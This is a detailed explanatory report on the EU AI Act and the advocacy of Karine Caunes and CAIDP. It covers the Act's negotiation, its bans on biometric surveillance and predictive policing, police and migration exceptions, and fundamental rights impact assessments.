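# Karine Caunes on the EU AI Act

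## Who Karine Caunes is and how the AI Act was made

Karine Caunes is a lawyer and scholar of European Union law. She edits the *European Law Journal* and directs Digihumanism, a centre that works on AI policy. She was global program director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation with an office in Washington, while the EU negotiated the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. From 2024, she also headed CAIDP's Brussels branch, CAIDP Europe. CAIDP supported the law from early on and kept asking for a stricter one. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

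### Career

Caunes earned her doctorate in EU and comparative law at the European University Institute in Florence. RegHorizon's profile *Karine Caunes* lists a research fellowship at New York University, a stay at Columbia Law School and teaching at universities from Paris to Budapest. It also lists a post as senior lawyer at the Academy of European Law, which trains legal practitioners. CAIDP Europe's biography *Karine Caunes* includes data protection, fundamental rights, disability, asylum and migration among her fields. Most of these also appear in CAIDP's demands on the Act.

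By November 2020 she was editor-in-chief of the *European Law Journal*. Caunes (2020), in *Editorial*, set out a new line for it. She wanted legal scholars to help rebuild European integration through criticism that also proposes something, rather than describe EU rules as a closed system or offer sophisticated explanations of the Union's crises without helping to resolve them. She argued that law cut off from people's lives loses its legitimacy and effectiveness. She considered integration through law one of the best means of securing a liberal and sustainable way of life, though not a cure for everything. The editorial mentions the digital revolution once, in a list of topical issues that includes climate change and migration. It came out five months before the Commission proposed the AI Act and contains nothing on how to regulate AI, but it does explain why the editor of an academic journal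 might also work for an advocacy group.

Her posts at CAIDP are harder to date. She was global program director by 8 December 2023, when she signed EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) under that title. She sat on CAIDP's board and ran its AI and Democratic Values Index, a report that compares the AI policies of 80 countries and also covers the EU institutions. CAIDP planned to launch the fourth edition on 4 April 2024, according to CAIDP Europe's *Upcoming events* (2024). According to EIPA's profile *Karine Caunes*, she represented CAIDP in the negotiations on the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In spring 2024, CAIDP Europe's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* quoted her asking the governments to adopt the amendments that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had proposed.

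CAIDP Europe opened on 21 May 2024 at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference (CPDP) in Brussels, with Caunes as executive director. Universiteit Leiden's *eLaw at CPDP.ai 2024* (2024) reports that she spoke for it that week on a plenary panel about the role of individuals in governing AI. She still held the post in June, when CAIDP Europe announced that she would take part in a meeting of AI experts at the OECD. She later moved to Digihumanism, where CPDP's profile *Karine Caunes* lists her as executive director, and she has kept her role at the journal.

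Few statements on the AI Act carry Caunes's name. This report attributes a view to her only where she signed the statement or a publication quotes her. It attributes everything else to the organisation that issued it, since her post there doesn't prove that she wrote it or agreed with every part. It treats the Index the same way because, although she edited it, it is a collective work.

### What the Act regulates

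The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As an EU regulation, it binds people and companies in every member state directly, without needing a national law to implement it. The European Commission describes it as the world's first comprehensive law on AI. Its stated purpose is to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to protect democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

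The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by the harm they can do, with stricter duties for higher risks. CAIDP Europe's *Council of the European Union Approves EU AI Act* summarises these tiers. Article 5 of the Act bans uses whose risk the legislators judged unacceptable, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or characteristics and treating them worse for a low score. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, may enter the EU market only if they meet certain requirements, and many must be listed in an EU database. Limited-risk systems have light transparency duties, such as letting people know they are talking to a chatbot. Most other AI software has no tier-specific duties.

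The Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market. It places others on the deployer, such as a hospital, bank or police force, which uses the system in its own work.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit badly into a scheme that ranks uses, because one model can have thousands of uses. The legislators wrote separate rules for these models during the negotiations.

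Most of the legal requirements for a system depend on its place in this scheme. The negotiators therefore spent much of their time deciding which uses to ban, which to list as high-risk, and what exceptions to grant the police.

### From proposal to law

Three institutions make EU laws of this kind. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, each settle on their own version and must then agree on a single text. They usually do so in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that includes the Commission. The Council's presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and the state holding it negotiates on behalf of the other governments.

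The Commission did not initially plan a law on AI. It asked an expert group for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, according to the scholarly introduction *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. It changed course after the group pointed to gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. It published a White Paper with a blueprint for regulation in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

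The Council adopted its position in December 2022, according to *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023), a paper by vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. In Parliament, the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees discussed a draft report in May 2022 and voted on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament voted in June 2023. ChatGPT had appeared by then, and Parliament's text added rules for generative AI to the Commission's proposal. It also lengthened the list of bans and added a duty to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, whose reports for the news site Euractiv appear on CAIDP's page *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, expected the hardest bargaining to be over high-risk categories, fundamental rights and foundation models, as general-purpose models were then commonly called.

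The trilogue ran from June to December 2023. Before the fifth political round, the Spanish presidency held six technical meetings with Parliament and spent two weeks in November consulting the other governments on possible compromises, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2023). The negotiators still had 21 unresolved issues when they met on 6 December, by Bertuzzi's count, and they reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December. Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, said this last round lasted 37 hours.

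Civil society groups objected to the procedure as well as the result. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) complained in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* that most of the compromises were made in this final stretch of negotiations. The first sitting alone lasted 22 hours without a break. Outside organisations had been sending papers to the negotiators and meeting them for more than two years, but they were not in the room when the negotiators settled the final text.

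The votes that followed changed little of substance. The member states' ambassadors approved the compromise on 2 February 2024. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes that this ended fears that Germany, France and Italy might still stop the law. Parliament endorsed the text in March, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with a staggered timetable, under which the bans applied first and most high-risk rules were due years later. In 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk rules further through the AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that the EU reopened the Act before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply.

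### CAIDP's part in the negotiations

On 1 March 2021, before there was a draft of the AI Act, CAIDP gave the European Parliament a statement on the "external dimensions" of AI, which made a general plea for a legally binding global framework. After the draft came out, CAIDP wrote in support of it and offered technical advice on amendments. CAIDP thought the Act might be the most important legal framework for protecting fundamental rights in the digital economy.

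CAIDP set out its detailed criticism in the *Statement on Proposed EU AI Regulation* of 28 July 2021, which goes through the Commission's text and recommends changes, from wider bans to independent checks on high-risk systems. It appeared three months after the proposal and well before Parliament or the Council had settled on a position, when an outside group has the best chance of getting an idea into the text. CAIDP also published a response, with a dozen recommendations, to a report that it thought made the draft's problems worse. In that response, it rejected the idea that rules for trustworthy AI hinder innovation. CAIDP Europe's programme, *Strategic Priority 1*, later described the supposed conflict between innovation and rights as a "fake narrative" that had spread while the EU was drafting the Act.

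Two further texts concern the trilogue. One is an appeal to the Swedish presidency of the Council, which ran from January to June 2023, to complete it within those six months. CAIDP warned that without a law, companies and authorities would deploy AI systems with no safeguards. The other is a list of changes for all three institutions to adopt before or during the trilogue, under four headings: pseudoscientific and discriminatory systems, fundamental rights, transparency and accountability, and the interests of society. CAIDP reproduces both texts without a title or date. The list compares its proposals with the Council's own "Approach", which suggests it was written after December 2022, and the appeal makes sense only before the summer of 2023.

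The appeal failed. Parliament had no negotiating position until the middle of June, two weeks before Sweden handed the Council presidency to Spain, and the deal came a little over five months after the date CAIDP had asked for. Speed also had a disadvantage for CAIDP, which wanted many changes, because Parliament's version was closer to its wishes than the Council's and Parliament needed the time to write it. CAIDP congratulated the two lead committees on amendments about children's rights, collective complaints and misinformation, which it counted as three of its five recommendations on risks to society. This is more a claim of agreement than of influence, because many other groups were lobbying the same committees.

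CAIDP also met members of Parliament in Washington in November 2021, May 2022 and November 2023. Its founder, Marc Rotenberg, shared a panel on AI and society with a member of Parliament at a conference in Florence in May 2023. CAIDP's record of these events does not mention Caunes, and CAIDP issued the papers in its own name.

Caunes was one of 34 individuals who, along with 70 organisations, signed an open letter to the negotiators on 8 December 2023, during the last round of talks. The negotiators reached a deal later that day. Rotenberg and CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, also signed the letter as individuals, and CAIDP signed as an organisation. The letter attacks the governments' demands on police use of AI and on national security in much harsher language than CAIDP's position papers. A coalition wrote it, so Caunes may have had no part in the wording.

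### The verdict of May 2024

When the Council approved the Act, CAIDP Europe published a notice with a comment from Caunes. She called the Act "a historic achievement" and added, "Now we must ensure it fulfills its purpose." She also announced work with other NGOs and academics on implementation and enforcement, and asked for an emphasis on fundamental rights as the way to trustworthy AI.

"Historic" was the official word for the Act, and Commissioner Thierry Breton opened his statement on the December deal with it. The word fits a law that is the first of its kind, whatever one thinks of the details, which Caunes did not discuss. Her second sentence expresses a mild reservation, since it implies that someone still has to make sure the law does its job. But she did not name any exemption she regretted or any CAIDP demand that had failed.

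This does not show that she was content with the text. Less than six months earlier she had signed a letter stating that no deal could be worth legalising "digital tools of oppression", and in May she did not say whether the negotiators had legalised them. Others who had signed the letter were blunter. After the deal, the digital rights group Access Now wrote in *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, "We aren't celebrating". ECNL warned of a loophole that let developers decide for themselves that a system was not high-risk.

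The occasion probably explains some of the difference. Access Now and ECNL were judging a deal reached days earlier, whereas Caunes was speaking about a finished law on the day her office opened. CAIDP Europe defines its task as the implementation of the AI Act, so its head has little reason to begin by criticising the law. That week she also led a workshop for advocates with two colleagues from other organisations. Its announcement, CAIDP Europe's *Governing AI* (2024), describes an EU "switching gears" from making AI policy to carrying it out. In her 2020 editorial, she had already expressed a preference for constructive criticism. Still, Caunes did not explain her choice of words.

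In its programme, CAIDP Europe promises to monitor any deletion from the Act's list of high-risk uses. It also promises to watch the technical standards that turn the Act's requirements into engineering practice, so that large technology companies cannot use them to rewrite the rules, and to go to court if necessary. In *Strategic Priority 3*, it calls the EU's package of AI laws one of the most comprehensive in the world and asks for supervisory authorities that are independent in practice as well as on paper. Its first complaint came within weeks, after the Commission gave details of its new AI Office on 29 May 2024. CAIDP Europe's *EU AI Office* (2024) welcomed the timing but regretted the secrecy around the office and the lack of discussion of fundamental rights at the office's first public webinar.

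## Banned uses of AI and biometric surveillance

CAIDP asked the EU to ban four uses of AI: biometric mass surveillance, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing. Biometric surveillance identifies people in public by their faces, voices or way of walking. Emotion recognition uses such data to infer what people feel, and biometric categorisation uses it to sort them into groups, for example by ethnicity. Predictive policing estimates who is likely to commit a crime, or where. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some form of all four, but each ban is narrower than CAIDP wanted, and most of the gaps benefit the police.

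### CAIDP's demands and the final text

The demands come from CAIDP's statement of July 2021 and its later list for the trilogue. In 2021 CAIDP argued that the bans should bind companies as well as public bodies, because it does not matter who uses a system that endangers people's rights and harms society. In the later list, it also asked the negotiators to remove the broad exclusions for law enforcement and the exclusion for national security. In both documents, it called for equal protection of asylum seekers and refugees. The table compares these demands with the current text of the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

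| CAIDP's demand | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban biometric mass surveillance | Bans live identification by the police in public places, with three exceptions; no ban on identification from recordings | Partly met |
| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
| Ban biometric categorisation | Bans inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception that mentions the police | Partly met |
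| Ban predictive policing | Bans predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits | Partly met |
| Bind companies as well as public bodies | Most bans do | Met, except for live identification |
| No broad exclusions for the police | Keeps exceptions for the police | Refused |
| No national security exclusion | Article 2(3) keeps it | Refused |
| Equal protection for asylum seekers | No ban aimed at migration or asylum | Refused |

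The police exception in the ban on biometric categorisation can be read in two ways. ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024), written with two other civil society groups, treats it as a blanket exception for law enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit it to labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. On that reading, the police could sort a collection of photographs but not use a camera to guess a passer-by's religion. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

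The ban on predictive policing depends on the word "solely". Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's summary of the guidelines, adds that the ban does not cover predictions about places. Software that sends patrols to a neighbourhood with a high predicted crime rate is therefore outside Article 5, even if this directs police attention at one ethnic group.

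### Why CAIDP called some systems pseudoscientific

CAIDP used the word "pseudoscientific" mainly for software that claims to detect emotions. Its trilogue list pairs the word with a demand that AI systems have scientific validity, so CAIDP presumably objected that such software lacks it.

CAIDP and Caunes both signed the open letter of 8 December 2023, which Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023) reproduces. The signatories traced emotion recognition, including AI "lie-detectors", to "eugenic, racist and ableist premises". They added that academics had widely discredited it, though they cited no research.

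The Act's preamble supports part of this criticism. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the preamble expresses "serious concerns" about emotion recognition because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person shows them inconsistently. A system that reads a frown as anger will misjudge many people. But the legislators limited the ban to workplaces and education, where employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor. A border guard has at least as much power over an asylum seeker, so this difference in power doesn't explain why the ban leaves out border control.

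### Live identification and recordings

A remote biometric identification system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It works in "real time" if it captures the data, compares it and identifies the person without significant delay. Short delays still count as "real time", so that the police cannot avoid the ban by adding a brief pause. Any other remote system, such as one that searches the previous day's video, counts as "post" identification.

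Article 5 bans real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
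- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The police can rely on these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They also need prior authorisation for each use, from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The authority must find the use necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to the time, place and people strictly required. In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

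The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They cannot make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based only on its output. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. ECNL writes that they can skip the assessment in urgent cases, but the Act allows them to postpone only the registration.

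### An example: facial recognition at a demonstration

Article 5 forbids the police from using live facial recognition at a demonstration to find out who is taking part, because this is not one of the three permitted purposes. If national law allows it, however, they could get authorisation to search for a particular person suspected of an offence in Annex II. The cameras would still scan other people's faces, and ECNL fears that such exceptions will let the authorities identify, harass or arrest protesters.

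If the police record the demonstration and search the video the next day, the ban does not apply. The Act treats this later, or "post", identification as high-risk, and Article 26(10) sets separate conditions for police use. But the AI Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules for biometrics and law enforcement until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's statement on the deal, carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Data protection law applies in the meantime, and ECNL notes that national authorities have used it to prohibit particular uses of facial recognition.

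The government might claim that the demonstration threatens national security. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the whole Act, including the bans, to the extent that they serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as state agencies, but the government's claim alone does not trigger it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the purpose is decisive, and police work against threats to public security counts as law enforcement. The ban on live identification therefore still applies if the police are keeping order or looking for suspects. If an intelligence agency uses the same cameras only to gather intelligence for national security, the Act, including its authorisation rule, does not apply.

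In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) wrote that AI surveillance could now freely target climate protests if the police have national security concerns. This claim is too broad on the Commission's reading. Its guidelines cite the Court's definition of national security, which concerns activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism, and few demonstrations would qualify. However, the government decides whether an operation concerns national security, and ECNL finds it unclear how the people affected could verify or challenge that decision.

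### The governments' case and the critics' reply

Maggiore and colleagues drew on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments later supported France's position. France also wanted police to be able to search for people who display a political opinion or religious belief, for example by wearing a badge, if those people are involved in violent extremism or pose a terrorist risk.

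Spain, which already used predictive policing, called it "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Denmark argued that a ban should be proportionate and apply only where there is a risk of discrimination. France also argued that companies might move to parts of the world with less concern for fundamental rights.

The December 2023 letter's signatories rejected the security argument, claiming that predictive policing and biometric categorisation are "ineffective at keeping us safe" as well as discriminatory. They offered no evidence for this, but the government statements that Maggiore and colleagues quote contain no evidence that the tools work either.

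The critics' legal argument is stronger. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam who also signed the letter, cited Court of Justice rulings from 2020 and 2022 on telecommunications companies that had kept customer data for national security reasons. By her account, the Court held that such companies remain subject to EU law and that a state must justify any national security exception. ECNL likewise accepts that national security can justify case-by-case exceptions, but not a general exemption. However, those rulings concerned data retention, and the Court has not yet said whether it would read Article 2(3) as narrowly.

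The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national and constitutional laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that oversight usually begins only after a violation and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

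CAIDP argued against blanket exemptions in a second open letter, about the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The DARE network, a human rights education group, names CAIDP as one of the four organisations that initiated the letter. In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), the version dated 5 March, the signatories asked that the treaty cover companies and public bodies equally. They also argued that international, European and national law already set safeguards for national security and defence, and that nothing justifies waiving them unconditionally. This leaves room for specific exceptions that a government can justify, but not for a blanket exemption, which would remove the need to justify them.

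Rotenberg and Hickok signed this letter. Caunes is not among the signatories, although she represented CAIDP in the treaty negotiations. The appeal failed on national security. ECNL reported in April 2024 that the final treaty contained a similarly broad exemption, and it thought the AI Act had been the deciding factor.

### Asylum seekers and migrants

CAIDP warned in 2021 that asylum seekers and refugees must not become test subjects for new technology, citing border systems that require fingerprints and facial images as an example. The Act's general bans protect migrants in some situations, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act covers Frontex, the EU's border agency. But the ban on emotion recognition does not cover asylum interviews. The ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, so it does not clearly apply to authorities identifying people for immigration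 purposes.

ECNL objects that the Act does not ban any uses of AI specific to migration, despite evidence that risk assessments of asylum seekers discriminate. It also warns that governments could use migration forecasts to help push people back across a border. The AI in the EU's large migration databases does not have to comply with the Act before 2030.

The governments had wanted wide latitude from the start. Their negotiating position of December 2022 already exempted migration authorities from requirements for high-risk systems, as the digital rights organisation CDT Europe noted. A year later, according to Maggiore and colleagues, Greece demanded that any ban explicitly exclude prisons and border zones.

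### CAIDP Europe's comments on the guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. CAIDP Europe submitted comments to the AI Office on what the guidelines should contain.

Several of CAIDP Europe's points appear in the guidelines. It wanted the guidelines to cover private companies explicitly, and they include examples of private firms as both providers and deployers. It also asked for a clear distinction between placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and the guidelines explain all three. For instance, an employer who uses software to read workers' emotions breaks the ban even if the supplier's contract prohibits that use.

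They also accept CAIDP Europe's point about dark patterns, interface designs that mislead or pressure users, and class them as manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers these only if they are likely to cause significant harm. This does not prove that CAIDP Europe changed the Commission's mind, since many others took part in the consultation and the Act already supported similar conclusions.

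CAIDP Europe also asked the Commission to recognise that analysing someone's language or culture can reveal their race. The Act makes this difficult because its ban on categorisation covers only inferences from biometric data. The ban might apply to software that infers ethnicity from the sound of a voice, but it is unlikely to apply to software that infers it from written text. The Bundesnetzagentur's summary of the guidelines keeps the restriction to biometric data and does not mention language.

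The last request concerned *Ligue des droits humains*, a Court of Justice judgment on the automated screening of airline passengers' data. CAIDP Europe drew three requirements from it: systems must produce traceable results, the people affected must be able to understand the criteria, and humans must review decisions that affect fundamental rights, using criteria set in advance. The third requirement overlaps with the guidelines on crime prediction. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's summary, software may support a human assessment based on verifiable facts but may not replace it. Article 5 already contained that condition, so the overlap is weak evidence that the Commission adopted CAIDP Europe's argument.

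The Commission went against CAIDP Europe, which wanted the prohibitions to cover systems that impede fundamental rights. The guidelines say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for companies, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to its public bodies, which could include the police. The bans became enforceable in August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under them.

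### The 2026 ban on nudification tools

The AI Omnibus extended Article 5 to "nudification" tools, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers video and audio, and a parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. Political groups in Parliament and several governments pressed for the ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus or among CAIDP's demands during the original negotiations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such images as sexual violence, particularly against women, and cites the spread of these tools as the reason for an explicit ban.

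A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. These can include training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output. A deployer is liable only for using a system to make such material on purpose. The ban on sexual images does not cover cartoonish depictions, or edits to an existing intimate image that expose nothing more, such as a change of background.

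According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the new provisions apply from 2 December 2026. Like most of Article 5, they bind private companies. In 2021, CAIDP had asked for every ban to do so. The Omnibus did not change the police exceptions for live identification.

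## Impact assessments and the rules for high-risk systems

When an AI use is risky but legal, the Act relies mainly on the organisations that build or deploy the system to check it. CAIDP wanted more outside control. In its trilogue list, it asked for impact assessments before deployment, independent third-party audits, registration by private users and records of serious incidents. The final Act requires impact assessments from some deployers and incident reports from providers. Private users don't have to register, and most providers assess their own systems.

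### Who checks the provider

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. In 2021 CAIDP recommended that certified third parties with no conflict of interest carry out these assessments. A provider that assesses its own product has such a conflict, because a bad result delays the sale.

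The negotiators mostly kept self-assessment. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Outside assessors have a role in only one of these areas, biometrics, as the European Union confirms in the preamble to the AI Omnibus. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which may require an outside assessor. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* also calls for third-party audits, warning that heavy reliance on technical standards and internal assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors.

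CAIDP did better on incidents. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting and record-keeping among the duties for high-risk systems.

### When a provider declares its system not high-risk

In the Commission's draft, every system intended for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The Council wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament wanted to cover only systems that posed a significant risk. Under Parliament's version, a developer that thought its system posed no significant risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to respond.

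CAIDP was one of more than 115 organisations that objected to self-assessment in September 2023. Their text, Access Now's *Joint statement*, is the fullest case against it that CAIDP signed. The signatories argued that companies would decide whether the law applied to them. They expected countries to interpret "high-risk" differently and authorities to lack the staff to check developers' claims. Unscrupulous developers, they said, could then avoid the rules and gain an advantage over responsible ones.

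The exemption survived in Article 6(3), in a narrower form. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a human reviews the result;
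- it prepares the ground for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that sorts benefit applications by type could therefore qualify for the exemption, but software that scores the applicants could not.

The provider must document its reasoning and, under Article 49(2), register the system in the EU database before marketing it. The Act drops Parliament's three-month check, so the provider does not have to wait for an authority's answer. The four conditions limit the discretion that CAIDP objected to, but an authority that suspects a wrong classification still has to find the system and ask for the documents.

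For law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, *Article 49* moves registration to a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, the entry for a self-exempted system omits the condition the provider relied on.

In December 2023, Caunes signed a letter under her own name criticising governments for trying to exempt police and migration uses of AI from transparency and accountability rules. The letter is reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights*. The demand that these uses appear in the public database came from other groups, in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, which CAIDP did not sign.

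### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), a written assessment of how a high-risk system may affect people's rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* contains the text, but the Omnibus has since changed the last two paragraphs.

Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do so only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Recital 96 lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services, so a private hospital may have to carry out a FRIA too.

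The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, and it must update the information if circumstances change. The FRIA must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information;
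- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, using a template from the AI Office. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, has helped draft the template. A deployer may be exempt from this requirement if the authority has allowed the system onto the market for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

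Article 27 does not require anyone to publish the FRIA. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Police and migration authorities register in the restricted section and leave the summary out. Private companies do not register their use, so the public may never learn that a bank has done a FRIA. If private users had to register, as CAIDP demanded, the database would at least show which companies use such systems.

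CAIDP Europe later asked that FRIAs use the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as their benchmark. Article 27 refers to fundamental rights but does not name the Charter or set a threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

### What the trilogue removed

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) that Parliament added in 2023 built on similar assessments in data protection law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the EU AI Act* (2024). Parliament's version applied to companies as well as public institutions (ECNL, *Big win for fundamental rights*, 2023).

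The trilogue removed most private companies from the scope of the fundamental rights impact assessment. It also removed two safeguards in Article 29a of Parliament's draft. A deployer that could not find a way to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. Deployers other than small and medium-sized companies would also have had to consult representatives of affected groups and bodies such as equality authorities, and give them six weeks to reply. Under the final Article 27, a welfare office can identify a serious risk to claimants, describe its response and still use the system, unless another law prohibits it.

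In September 2023, more than 150 professors backed an appeal by the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre, to keep a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for public and private users, ANSA (2023) reported. According to DPIALab, a research group in Brussels, they also wanted deployers to disclose the results, involve the people affected and work with independent public authorities. In November, Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, warned that the negotiators were weakening Parliament's proposal.

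In its trilogue list, CAIDP demanded mandatory assessments before deployment but did not mention consultation or publication of the results. Criticisms of the FRIA on those two points come from other groups. In 2021, CAIDP had also called for a ban on private companies scoring people unless the companies had met all their legal obligations and completed an algorithmic impact assessment first.

### An example: one scoring program, three users

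Suppose a company sells software that gives people a reliability score based on their personal records. A public welfare office uses it to help decide who receives benefits, a bank to decide who gets a loan, and a private employer to rank job applicants. Annex III lists all three uses, and the provider cannot claim the exemption in Article 6(3) because the software profiles people.

| | Welfare office | Bank | Private employer |
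|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use high-risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it do a FRIA? | Yes, as a public body | Yes, because it assesses creditworthiness | No |
| Must it notify the authority of the results? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must it register its use? | Yes, with a summary of the FRIA | No | No |

Whether the bank must carry out a FRIA depends on how it uses the software. It would not have to if it used the same program to hire staff. A private hospital that provides a public service probably would have to, even for hiring.

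The employer must still tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and data protection law may require a separate assessment. But losing a job opportunity can harm someone as much as being refused a loan, and the Act does not require this employer to consider that risk in a FRIA. CAIDP's 2021 proposal would have required an assessment from both the bank and the employer.

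### Does the FRIA duplicate data protection law?

Opponents of the FRIA argued that it repeats the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The EU's general data protection law already requires a DPIA when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. A bank that scores loan applicants would often have to do both.

Others object to the cost of the Act as a whole. European AI Forum (2025), an industry group, argued that EU rules hold back European AI companies, including start-ups and small firms. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reported that several scholars feared the Act's compliance duties could slow deployment and innovation. The FRIA's actual cost is hard to know because no deployer has yet had to complete one under the Act.

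In a legal opinion, the data rights consultancy AWO (2023) responded to the claim of duplication. It argued that DPIAs have limits that a FRIA could overcome. It also argued that the provider's risk management cannot replace a FRIA, because a provider cannot fully assess how a system will affect rights once someone else deploys it. AWO thought the overlap between DPIAs and FRIAs was easy to resolve.

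The campaign group Avaaz (2023) replied to the argument about costs. A deployer that finds a problem early can ask the provider to fix it, or can change its own use of the system, for example by leaving out data likely to cause bias. Avaaz expected this to save companies money by preventing lawsuits and damage to their reputation. That may be true for a large bank, but a small firm pays for the assessment even if nobody would ever have sued it.

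The Omnibus adopted a compromise that lets deployers refer to the relevant parts of an existing DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. Article 27 used to say only that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. The change meets most of the objection about duplication while keeping the assessment of rights that a DPIA may not cover.

### The letter on independent supervisors

Most FRIAs from private companies will reach only the market surveillance authority, so their effect depends heavily on its willingness to act. FRA (2025) argued that self-assessments work only when independent, well-resourced bodies oversee them.

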